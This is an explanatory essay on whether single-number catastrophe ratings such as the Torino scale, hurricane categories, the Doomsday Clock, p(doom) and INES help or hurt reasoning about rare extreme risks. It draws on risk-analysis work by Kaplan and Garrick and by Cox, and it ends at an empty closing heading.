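# Do single-number catastrophe ratings help or hurt reasoning about unlikely extreme risks?

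## What catastrophe ratings are and how to tell whether they help

A catastrophe rating is one number, level or clock time that represents the size of a disaster risk. Astronomers use a scale from 0 to 10 to rate asteroids that might hit the Earth, and meteorologists sort hurricanes into categories 1 to 5. A board of experts sets a "Doomsday Clock" each January. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Supporters value such ratings because almost anyone can understand a single number, but critics object that it leaves out most of what a person needs to judge a disaster that is very unlikely and very bad.

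In early 2025 an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told reporters that the asteroid 2024 YR4 ranked three out of 10, according to ABC7's *Probability of asteroid striking Earth in the next decade increases, NASA says*. Under the official definitions, which NASA publishes, level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision "capable of localized destruction". The rating doesn't give the exact chance, the date, the place, or how soon astronomers expect to know more. Readers who don't look up the definition could mistake three out of 10 for a 30% chance of impact. The probability peaked at 3.1%, for an impact in December 2032, and new observations had cut it to 0.004% by the end of February, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

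### Four ways of making a rating

Astronomers compute an asteroid's rating on the Torino scale from the estimated probability that it will hit the Earth and the estimated energy the impact would release. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. The rating doesn't depend on how much time remains before the encounter, so Binzel (2000), in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommended that astronomers always report the date with the number. He also conceded that a problem with several dimensions has no "unique or perfect translation" into one. The scale is mainly for the public, though MIT News said at its launch that scientists and science journalists could also use it, at different levels of complexity.

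Forecasters assign a hurricane's category by its maximum sustained wind speed, without using any probability. A storm with winds of 111 to 129 miles per hour is a Category 3. The category does not account for storm surge, rainfall flooding or tornadoes, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, although all three can be deadly in hurricanes of any category.

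On the Doomsday Clock, midnight stands for global catastrophe. A board of 18 experts who meet twice a year sets the clock for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The board's members judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. They do not feed data into a computer to get the time, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. In January 2026 they chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting so far, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

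A p(doom) is one person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put his above 99%. People who give these estimates may have different events and time periods in mind, and people in the field dispute how much the figures mean.

| Rating | Who makes it | Inputs | Range | Intended audience | Can anyone check it afterwards? |
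|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | Astronomers, by a fixed rule | Estimated impact probability and energy | 0 to 10 | The public, through journalists | Partly: each asteroid hits or misses, but high ratings are very rare |
| Hurricane category (Saffir-Simpson scale) | Government forecasters | Maximum sustained wind | 1 to 5 | The public and emergency officials | Yes, against the wind that instruments record |
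| Doomsday Clock | The Bulletin's board | Judgment of nuclear, climate and technological threats | No fixed limits; 17 minutes to 85 seconds so far | The public, policy makers and scientists | No: no event corresponds to a given time |
| p(doom) | Any individual | Personal judgment | 0 to 100% | None fixed; it began as shorthand among people discussing AI risk | Hardly: at most one event, often with no end date |

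How people produce a rating largely determines how it can mislead. Errors in an asteroid's estimated orbit or size carry over into its Torino value. A hurricane category can be accurate about the wind even when storm surge or flooding causes most of the deaths. Doomsday Clock settings are comparable from year to year only if the experts apply the same standard as the group's membership changes. A p(doom) estimate is only as clear as the person's definition of doom.

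### Probability, severity and the terms built on them

Probability is how likely an event is. A fair die has a one in six chance, about 17%, of landing on any given face. Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Measured by homes destroyed, a flood that destroys 200 homes is twice as severe as one that destroys 100.

Expected loss combines the two. For each possible outcome one multiplies its probability *p* by its severity *s*, and then adds up the results:

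expected loss = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

Suppose a dam has a 10% chance each year of a minor failure that kills 5 people and a 0.1% chance of a collapse that kills 10,000. The minor failure contributes 0.5 expected deaths a year and the collapse contributes 10, so about 95% of the expected loss comes from an outcome that most residents will never see. Extreme risks usually follow this pattern, which is why a small probability can deserve a lot of attention. Expected loss is also a simplification, since a 1% chance of 1,050 deaths gives the same total of 10.5. Risk analysts distinguish such cases with an exceedance curve, which plots, for each amount of harm, the probability of at least that much.

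A horizon is the period that a probability covers. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 53% over seventy-five. Two people who agree about the yearly risk can therefore give very different figures if one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the rest of the century.

None of the four ratings measures expected loss. The Torino scale comes closest because it combines probability and severity, though in broad bands. Hurricane categories rate the severity of one hazard but not its probability. A p(doom) is the probability of an outcome whose severity is only loosely defined. The Clock has no defined relation to probability or severity, except that a later time means a worse situation.

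### Why rare events make calibration hard to test

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. The result on any single day can't show this. Similarly, 2024 YR4's miss does not show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong, because about 97 of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of impact would miss.

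Testing the figure properly requires many cases, which do not exist. The European Space Agency lists every known object with some chance of hitting the Earth, and its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) put the total at 2,221. Nearly all such objects rate 0. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, found only two asteroids that had ever rated above 1 before 2024 YR4, one at level 2 in 2006 and one, Apophis, at level 4 in 2004. All three turned out to be false alarms. Suppose astronomers had given each of them a 3% chance of impact, close to the peak for both Apophis and 2024 YR4. The chance of three misses was about 91% if 3% was right, and about 99% if the true chance of impact was ten times smaller. Three misses were likely either way, so they hardly favour one figure over the other.

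An error of that size is quite possible. NASA's asteroid-tracking center, quoted by Gizmodo, warned that a calculated impact probability may well be several times too high or too low, and that the error is occasionally tenfold or worse. It would take 99 misses in a row to reject a stated 3% probability at the usual one-in-twenty significance level. At a rate of three asteroids in about two decades, that would take about 700 years, though better telescopes would shorten the time.

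Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them. If one person puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives, then the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. The evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An estimate without a time limit can't be tested even this weakly, because there is no date on which to compare it with events. Forecasters can build up a record on more frequent events, such as elections or wars, but using that record to support an extinction estimate assumes that skill carries over from common events to unprecedented ones.

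Calibration does not apply to the Doomsday Clock. In answers to readers' questions reposted by the website Middle East Transparent, the Bulletin states that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". One can still ask whether its hands move toward midnight when the danger rises and back when the danger falls, but answering that requires an independent measure of the danger.

### Accuracy, attention and action

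Even a perfectly calibrated number might do its audience no good, and the people who make and promote ratings mostly have further aims. Binzel wanted to convey how much public concern an asteroid warrants. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* presents the Torino scale as a guide to how experts, governments and the public should respond. The Bulletin wants its Clock to warn people and spur them to act. Three tests follow from these aims:

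- **Accuracy.** Does the rating make beliefs more accurate? An experimenter can give some people the rating and others a percentage or a plain description, and then see whose beliefs about probability and severity come closest to the best available estimate.
- **Attention.** Does the rating direct attention in proportion to the risk? News coverage, web searches, research time and money all leave records, which one can compare with the expected loss from different risks.
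- **Action.** Does the rating lead people to do what a well-informed person in their position would do? For most asteroid alerts the suitable action for an ordinary citizen is to do nothing.

Each test should compare the rating with what people would have had without it, which is usually a headline or a bare percentage and seldom a full technical report.

A rating can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it can be calculated correctly and still draw attention out of all proportion to the risk. *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, by Mulligan and Chapman, recounts how news media alarmed the public in July 2002 about an asteroid named 2002 NT7. Its Torino value was near the boundary between 0 and 1, which meant no concern. But reporters had taken the asteroid's value on the Palermo scale, a logarithmic rating for specialists, from technical websites, and they stressed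 that this value was positive for the "first time". The Palermo scale was only a year old, so Mulligan and Chapman compared the claim to calling a plane crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century.

An exaggerated storm warning gives people false beliefs but may still get them to leave a house that is about to flood. A correct Category 1 rating may lead them to stay if they mistake it for a measure of the whole storm.

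A rating's effect on action is the hardest of its effects to establish, because the rating changes when the underlying facts do. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observatories around the world joined in tracking the asteroid after it reached level 3 on the Torino scale. But it reached level 3 when its impact probability passed 1%, and astronomers already knew that probability. They might well have tracked the asteroid in the same way without the Torino scale.

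### The case for a single number

The simplest argument for ratings is that people understand them quickly. When the Torino scale was new, ESA quoted Binzel's comparison with earthquakes, in which a Californian who hears that a magnitude 1 earthquake will strike tomorrow would answer, "So what?" That answer is right, and reaching it takes no knowledge of seismology. Ratings are also easy to repeat. A single digit can pass accurately from an astronomer to a reporter to a reader, while a sentence with a probability, a size range and a date is easier to get wrong. And if a rating's definition stays the same, people can compare this year's risk with last year's.

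Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist at the Southwest Research Institute in Colorado, and Brendan Mulligan drew on these advantages in *NEO Impact Hazard Scales in the Context of Other Hazard Scales* (2002). They argued that all astronomers should use one scale for near-Earth objects (NEOs), and that it should be very simple, "e.g. one-dimensional". The version the public sees should stay the same for decades, even if specialists adjust the calculations behind it, and it should suggest how a prudent person would react at each level. Some critics wanted a Torino scale with two or three dimensions. Chapman and Mulligan replied that no other hazard scale is presented to the public in that form, and they said that even educated lay people rarely understand two-dimensional graphs. Even Chesley (2002), presenting the far more technical Palermo scale, called it "appropriate, indeed necessary" to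 avoid complexity in a scale like Torino's.

Mulligan and Chapman took the earthquake scale as their model. Seismologists officially gave up the original Richter scale and argued among themselves about logarithms and decimals, but the public kept hearing a "magnitude" of roughly 1 to 10 and didn't notice the change. Mulligan and Chapman were arguing from experience with other hazards. They ran no experiment and offered no data for their claim about graphs. The analogy also has a weak point. By their own account, Californians understand magnitudes because they have felt earthquakes and learned which numbers go with which shaking. A magnitude also usually describes an earthquake that has already happened, so there is no probability to misread. People who hear a Torino value or a p(doom) have neither advantage.

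The demand that a rating come with advice is more convincing, because it does not depend on experience of the hazard. Mulligan and Chapman praised the index of ultraviolet radiation for including practical steps to avoid sunburn, and they faulted the Torino scale for lacking such advice. Its level 1 called for "careful monitoring", an instruction useful only to astronomers. A 2005 revision kept the numbers, colors and calculations (Rayl 2005) but rewrote the descriptions to make clearer who should respond. Levels 2 to 4, previously labeled "meriting concern", were now described as meriting attention from astronomers but not necessarily from the public.

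## What is lost when a risk becomes one number

Judging what a rating leaves out requires some idea of what a full description of a risk would contain. Engineers still teach the answer that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave. The two consultants, who took most of their examples from nuclear power, proposed three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each way things can go wrong then gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set:

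*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

For an illustration, take the dam from the earlier example and add a partial breach that has a 1% chance each year and would kill 200 people. Suppose also that at most one of the failures can happen in any year. Listing the scenarios from mild to severe, and adding up their probabilities from the bottom row, gives the last column:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
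|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failure | 10% | 5 | 11.1% |
| Partial breach | 1% | 200 | 1.1% |
| Collapse | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The last column gives the dam's exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve. With three scenarios it looks like a staircase, and it becomes smooth with many. The expected loss is the area under the curve, here 12.5 deaths a year. Many other curves have the same area, so someone who knows only the expected loss can't tell whether the dam kills a dozen people in a typical year or 10,000 people once in 800 years.

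Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Multiplying can give a rare, terrible scenario the same score as a frequent, minor one, and they thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all". They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to convey risk. They also pointed out that the risk curves of two designs can cross. For example, one reactor might be more likely to have a small accident and the other more likely to have a large one. Neither is riskier overall until someone decides how much worse the large accident would be. An analyst can build that decision into a formula and give each reactor a single score, but people who see only the scores can't see the decision or disagree with it.

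Kaplan and Garrick argued from logic and did not test whether people make worse decisions with one number than with a curve. They also accepted that their own description could be incomplete. Critics of a well-known 1975 study of reactor safety had objected that a list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts should add a row for "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. This method works better for estimating probability than damage. After a thousand reactor-years without a surprise, it is unlikely that surprises happen more often than about once in 330 reactor-years, but analysts can't tell from that record how bad a surprise would be. In a list of extreme risks, the "other" row could account for most of the expected loss.

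TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, explains that expected loss is still one of several summaries an analyst can calculate from the triplets. Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) estimate likelihood and severity separately for each scenario, in broad bands, then combine the results in a report card.

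### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose an industry has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and humanity has a 1 in 80 million chance each year of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. Both risks have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year.

A government that cared only about expected deaths would pay the same to halve either risk, but it would need very different plans for each. The industrial accident will happen about ten times in a century, so hospitals can prepare for it, insurers can price it, and inspectors can count accidents to see whether new safety rules work. The extinction disaster has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of happening in a century, and no hospital or compensation fund would help afterwards, so all the money has to go into prevention. Many people would also consider extinction worse than 8 billion separate deaths because it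 rules out every later generation, a loss that expected deaths don't include.

The two risks also differ in how much further research might be worth. A few decades of records can be used to tell whether the industrial accident happens about once in ten years or once in a hundred. The extinction estimate can't be checked this way, so it could be a thousand times too low without anyone noticing. The expected loss would then be 100,000 deaths a year instead of 100. Research into the causes of such a disaster could therefore change the estimate enormously, and might be worth far more than another study of the accident, if researchers can find relevant evidence.

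A single probability can hide as much as a single expected loss. Imagine one disaster that has a known 1% chance of happening each year. For another, experts are split evenly between two theories, one on which the yearly chance is 0% and one on which it is 2%. Next year's probability is 1% in both cases. Over a century, the probability of at least one disaster is:

- known 1% a year: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
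- even chance of 0% or 2% a year: ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

The gap arises because doubling the yearly risk raises the risk over a century only from 63% to 87%, since many of the extra disasters would come after one has already happened. Half of 87% is about 43%. Over ten years the two cases hardly differ, at 9.6% and 9.1%. If the disaster can repeat, the average number of disasters in a century is one in both cases. Extinction can't repeat, so the probability that it happens at all is what matters.

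Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often an event would occur in a very long series of trials, and "probability" for a person's confidence about that frequency. In their terms, the known risk has one exceedance curve, while the disputed risk has two, each with a 50% probability. They held that a full description of a risk needs the whole family of curves.

Whether research is worth paying for depends on whether the annual risk is known to be 1% or is an average of two equally likely theories, one with a risk of 0% and the other 2%. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and full protection costs $0.8 billion a year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year in both cases, so protection is worth buying. If the risk is known to be 1%, more research would not change that decision. If it is either 0% or 2%, a study that found the right theory would let the government cancel the protection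 half the time, saving an average of $0.4 billion a year. Fifty years without a disaster would also reduce the probability of the 2% theory from 50% to about 27%, and next year's risk from 1% to about 0.5%, while a risk known to be 1% would stay the same.

### Sorting risks into levels

Most catastrophe ratings sort risks into a few levels, so they are coarser than a probability or an expected loss. They can group very different risks together and separate nearly identical ones. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a warning scheme for heavy rain in Sydney in which an 11% chance of more than 100 millimeters leads to a yellow warning and a 9% chance leads to none. A 39% chance falls in the same band as 11%. The Torino scale's boundaries can likewise put asteroids that pose nearly identical risks at different levels.

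Levels also can't be added. Two expected losses of 10 deaths add up to 20, but nobody can work out how many "low" risks amount to a "medium" one. An organization could face hundreds of low risks that together exceed its single high one, and it couldn't tell this from its ratings.

Many organizations assign levels with a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side, probability along the other, and cells usually colored green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox asked when these colors would agree with probability multiplied by severity. He set out three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains step by step. A matrix has *weak consistency* if every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. It has *betweenness* if a risk that grows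 in both probability and severity must cross a cell of another color to get from green to red. It has *consistent coloring* if equal risks get the same color.

No grid can fully satisfy consistent coloring. Risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, probability × severity = constant, and the vertical and horizontal borders of the cells can't follow it. Cox therefore required consistent coloring only for the red and green cells, and proved that even then the lowest-severity column and the lowest-probability row must be entirely green, and the column and row next to them can't contain any red. A 3×3 matrix has exactly one permissible coloring, with red only in the top right corner.

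If the whole lowest-probability row of a risk matrix is green, a very unlikely disaster rates green no matter how many people it would kill. The proof that this row must be green assumes that both axes start at zero, so that every cell in the row contains some negligible risks. A matrix with logarithmic axes, in which each band covers probabilities ten times higher than the last, can avoid an all-green row if its bands cover a wide enough range.

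Cox also showed that a matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. In an example that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under a military safety standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce leak counts as negligible damage, so the small leaks rate medium and the large leak rates high, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

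Worse, a matrix can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated, which means that the more severe risks tend to be the rarer ones. Cox's illustration, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, present it, uses a matrix of two rows and two columns and a set of risks that all obey the equation:

frequency = *z* − severity

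Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the border between "low" and "high" is 0.5, and each risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency and severity of 0.375 falls in the low cell, and its size is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A risk with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 falls in a medium cell, though its size is only 0.035. Every medium risk is smaller than 0.125 and every low risk is larger, so whenever the matrix ranks one of these risks above another it is wrong, while a coin flip would be right half the time.

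Negative correlation makes this failure possible but doesn't guarantee it. If *z* is 1.2 instead, the largest risks on the line fall into the high cell, so the matrix ranks them correctly. But worse catastrophes tend to be rarer, and Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same pattern among many hazards in ordinary safety work, because managers have already made the most serious ones less frequent.

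### What defenders of matrices reply

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires. The infections that the matrix rated medium were still larger risks than those it rated low. But the matrix distinguished poorly between risks, since those rated low differed in size by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found risks rated in the wrong order only after they added four points generated from a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these points were rated medium with sizes of 0.21 and 0.50, while a common virus with a size of at least 3 was rated low.

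The study gives matrices only modest support. Its authors chose the severity scores themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV, and other scores would have changed the sizes. They concluded that organizations shouldn't abandon matrices, because filling one in makes staff discuss what could go wrong, but should never treat the result as the decision. Cox had also conceded, in a passage that the software publisher Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices "can indeed be very useful" when probability and severity rise together.

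Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight program, made a different objection in the comments on Eight to Late's article. He argued that probability and impact are both distributions, so multiplying two single values is wrong. His program defined five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms and had a board review each risk. The article's author agreed about the distributions but replied that Cox's results apply to the many organizations that do multiply single values. Alleman's view is close to Kaplan and Garrick's, and it is a better argument for careful review than for color ratings.

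Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, fix the matrix by linking it to an exceedance curve. In some warning schemes, forecasters give separate probabilities for moderate, severe and extreme weather. A forecast of 9% for each produces no warning, because no single figure reaches the 10% threshold, while a forecast of 11% for moderate weather and 0% for anything worse produces a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, including a 9% chance of extreme weather. Taggart and Wilke instead ask for the probabilities of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", which forecasters can read directly off the curve. The highest of the three resulting warning levels applies, and a rise in likelihood or severity can no longer lower it.

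Their method removes one source of error but still leaves the public with a color. In two randomized experiments with 2,699 people, described in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found that matrices did not always work better than the same facts in words. Designers also often fail to follow Cox's rules. Most of the oil-industry papers examined in an article in the trade magazine JPT used colors inconsistently, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones.

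### A top level with no ceiling

The highest level of a scale often has no upper limit, so it covers everything from the very bad to the worst imaginable. For example, the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents share the top level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES).

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990. They meant each of its seven levels to be about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). An event that causes one death from radiation is a level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island a level 5, and the 1986 accident at Chernobyl a level 7. Officials score an event on its effect on people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and how far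 the plant's safety provisions failed. The rating is the highest of these three scores, so it doesn't show the other two. If safety provisions fail without consequences, the rating can't exceed level 3, even if one more failure would have caused an accident as severe as Chernobyl.

Level 7 begins at a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131, according to the definition the IAEA quoted in April 2011. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and officials count other substances as the amount of iodine-131 that would have the same effect on people. Japan's government provisionally rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident level 5 on March 18, 2011, and raised it to level 7 on April 12 after new calculations of how much radioactivity had escaped.

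METI's *INES Rating on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011), from the Japanese ministry then responsible for nuclear safety, gives two estimates of Fukushima's release, 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels. Its figure for Chernobyl is 5.2 million, 8 to 14 times as much. The ministry stated near the top of its announcement that Fukushima had released about 10% as much. UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) reported the accidents' shared INES level in its headline and the 10% figure in its text, along with an official's remark that the accidents were "very different".

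Later estimates support the tenfold ratio. *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, a table by the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), draws on a 2021 report by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. It lists about 1.76 million terabecquerels of iodine-131 for Chernobyl and 120,000 for Fukushima. For caesium-137, it lists about 85,000 for Chernobyl and 10,000 for Fukushima. The Japanese ministry's conversion counted each unit of caesium-137 as about 40 units of iodine-131, so Chernobyl released the equivalent of about 5.2 million terabecquerels of iodine-131 and Fukushima 520,000, a ratio of 10. The ratio is uncertain, mainly because researchers had to reconstruct Fukushima's release. The UN committee's 2013 ranges, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, are consistent with ratios from about 4 to 15.

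Each level on INES is supposed to represent a tenfold increase in severity, so a scale without a top would separate Fukushima and Chernobyl. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* describes a proposed alternative that takes the logarithm of 20 times the release in terabecquerels, which puts Fukushima at 7.0 and Chernobyl at 8.0. That number would still miss part of the difference, because it measures the amount released rather than the harm done. Japan's Ministry of the Environment cites the UN committee's finding that Fukushima's consequences were much milder than Chernobyl's, partly because its reactors had containment structures that held back most of the radioactive material from the melted fuel.

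A defender of INES could fairly answer that level 7 told the public what it needed to know, that this was among the gravest nuclear accidents ever. But an open top level discards the most important information about risks that could grow much larger. On a scale whose top level started at a million deaths, a disaster that killed a million people would get the same rating as one that killed all 8 billion, though the second is 8,000 times as severe. If the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss, as they do for the dam, that single level covers most of the expected loss without distinguishing among those outcomes.

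### When one number is enough

The IAEA tells officials not to base emergency measures on INES levels, which are meant to put events in perspective. Kaplan and Garrick likewise held that people can judge a risk acceptable only by comparing it with the costs, benefits and risks of the alternatives. The information a number needs to convey therefore depends on the decision people will use it to make.

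If only one choice depends on the risk, and the number is the quantity that decides it, nothing needed is lost. Suppose a builder can lower a crane for $2,000. If the crane stays up and a gust exceeds 90 kilometers per hour, it will suffer $20,000 of damage. Lowering it pays when

probability × $20,000 > $2,000,

which means when the probability is above 10%. Taggart and Wilke use the same threshold in an example of a warning rule for damaging gusts. The builder doesn't need an exceedance curve. Nor does it matter whether the forecaster is sure of a 12% chance or thinks that 4% and 20% are equally likely, as long as the builder has to decide before anyone can learn more.

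A single warning level is inadequate when users have different costs. A hospital that can spend $2,000 to protect equipment worth $200,000 should act once the probability reaches 1%. A forecast of 5% is enough for the hospital to decide to act and the builder to decide to wait, but a warning that starts at 10% is right only for the builder. Even the probability is inadequate if the builder is also choosing how strong a crane to buy, because that choice depends on the chances of much stronger gusts over the crane's lifetime. Similarly, an insurer can base its premiums on the expected loss but needs to know about the worst years to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

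Expected deaths are enough to settle a choice if the people deciding count every death equally and can't usefully wait for more evidence. A transport department that can afford to repair only one of two dangerous junctions, which would cost the same to repair, comes close to meeting those conditions. A government choosing between the 1 in 10 accident and the 1 in 80 million disaster does not, because its citizens may disagree about whether losing all 8 billion people at once is worse than losing 100 a year for 80 million years.

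## How the Torino scale turns impact odds and energy into one number

The Torino scale combines an asteroid's impact probability and impact energy into one rating. Astronomers first estimate both within days of discovering the asteroid, and they revise the estimates whenever new observations arrive. The rating for 2024 YR4, for example, rose to level 3 and fell back to 0 within two months of its discovery.

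### From a moving dot to a probability

A telescope records an asteroid's position against the background stars. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same set of positions. In the simplest method of estimating the impact probability, astronomers draw some of these orbits at random, favoring those that fit the data best, and calculate where each would take the asteroid on the date of a close approach. If 50 out of 100,000 orbits hit the Earth, the impact probability is 0.05%.

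Three centers independently calculate impact probabilities, using the same observations but their own methods: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, ESA's coordination center in Italy, and an Italian service called NEODyS. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, a review for NASA, describes how much judgment this took. About 20% of the data on 2024 YR4 came in an old format that couldn't include error estimates, so analysts gave some of these observations less weight and left others out. They also excluded positions measured against outdated star catalogs. In late January 2025, CNEOS put the impact probability at 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%.

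### From brightness to energy

Astronomers can rarely measure the mass of a newly found asteroid, so they infer it from brightness. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, set out the usual steps. The diameter in kilometers is

*D* = 1,329 × 10^(−*H*/5) ÷ √albedo

where *H* is the asteroid's absolute magnitude, a measure of intrinsic brightness that is lower for brighter objects, and albedo is the share of sunlight it reflects. Treating the asteroid as a sphere and assuming a density gives its mass *m*, and the impact energy is ½*mv*², where *v* is its speed when it hits.

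For 2024 YR4, one team measured an *H* of about 23.9. The standard albedo of 0.154 that Chesley and colleagues proposed then gives a diameter of 56 meters, and their standard density, 2.6 times that of water, gives a mass of about 240,000 tonnes. An impact at 17 kilometers per second would have released as much energy as 8 million tons of TNT, or 8 megatons.

The albedo is a guess until someone measures it, and early estimates of 2024 YR4's diameter ranged from 40 to 90 meters. Since mass grows with the cube of the diameter, that range corresponds to energies from about 3 to 34 megatons. Chesley and colleagues noted that the error is usually smaller because dark asteroids, which must be larger than bright ones to look equally bright from Earth, also tend to be less dense. Brightness alone therefore usually gives the mass to within a factor of about two. The first guess for 2024 YR4 was close.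 Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, used data from the James Webb Space Telescope to put the diameter at about 61 meters.

### From two estimates to a level

The technical definition of the Torino scale is a diagram with impact probability along one axis and energy along the other. Lines divide it into regions, and each region has a level, a color and a short text. This table condenses the texts that NASA publishes:

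| Level | Color | Collision | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively no chance, or an object too small to matter | None |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely | No public attention |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely | Attention by astronomers |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% or more, with localized destruction | Attention by astronomers, and by the public and officials if less than ten years away |
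| 4 | Yellow | 1% or more, with regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Possible government planning if less than ten years away |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Possible government planning if less than thirty years away |
| 7 | Orange | Very close pass by a large object, with an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | International planning |
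| 8 | Red | Certain, with localized destruction | None given |
| 9 | Red | Certain, with regional devastation | None given |
| 10 | Red | Certain, with global catastrophe | None given |

Any impact below 1 megaton rates 0 on the Torino scale, even if it is certain. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about 0.5 megatons, so it would have rated 0 even if astronomers had seen it coming. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

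For objects above 1 megaton, the impact probability needed to reach level 1 instead of level 0 falls as the energy rises. That threshold was near 1 in 2,000 for 2024 YR4. According to Deen and Lam, 2025 FA22, an asteroid of roughly 100 meters, reached level 1 with a probability of only 1 in 8,300. The yellow levels 3 and 4 begin at 1%, and the red levels begin at 99%, the probability at which *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* defines a collision as certain.

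The only higher level for localized destruction is 8, so an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 therefore stays at level 3 while its probability of impact climbs from 1% to 99% and its expected loss grows 99-fold. The best response would change long before the probability reached 99%. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who led a study of possible missions to 2024 YR4, told Borzych that speed would have helped if a somewhat larger object had faded from view with an impact probability of 10% or more. Anyone announcing a 90% chance of impact as "level 3" would probably include the percentage, but people would then be relying on the percentage rather than the rating.

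The levels also do not rank asteroids by expected loss. An object with a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe can rate no higher than 7, while one that is certain to devastate a small area rates 8, even if the area is a desert. The descriptions of the red levels give only the type of damage and how often such impacts happen, although these are the levels at which people would most want advice.

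### What specialists use instead

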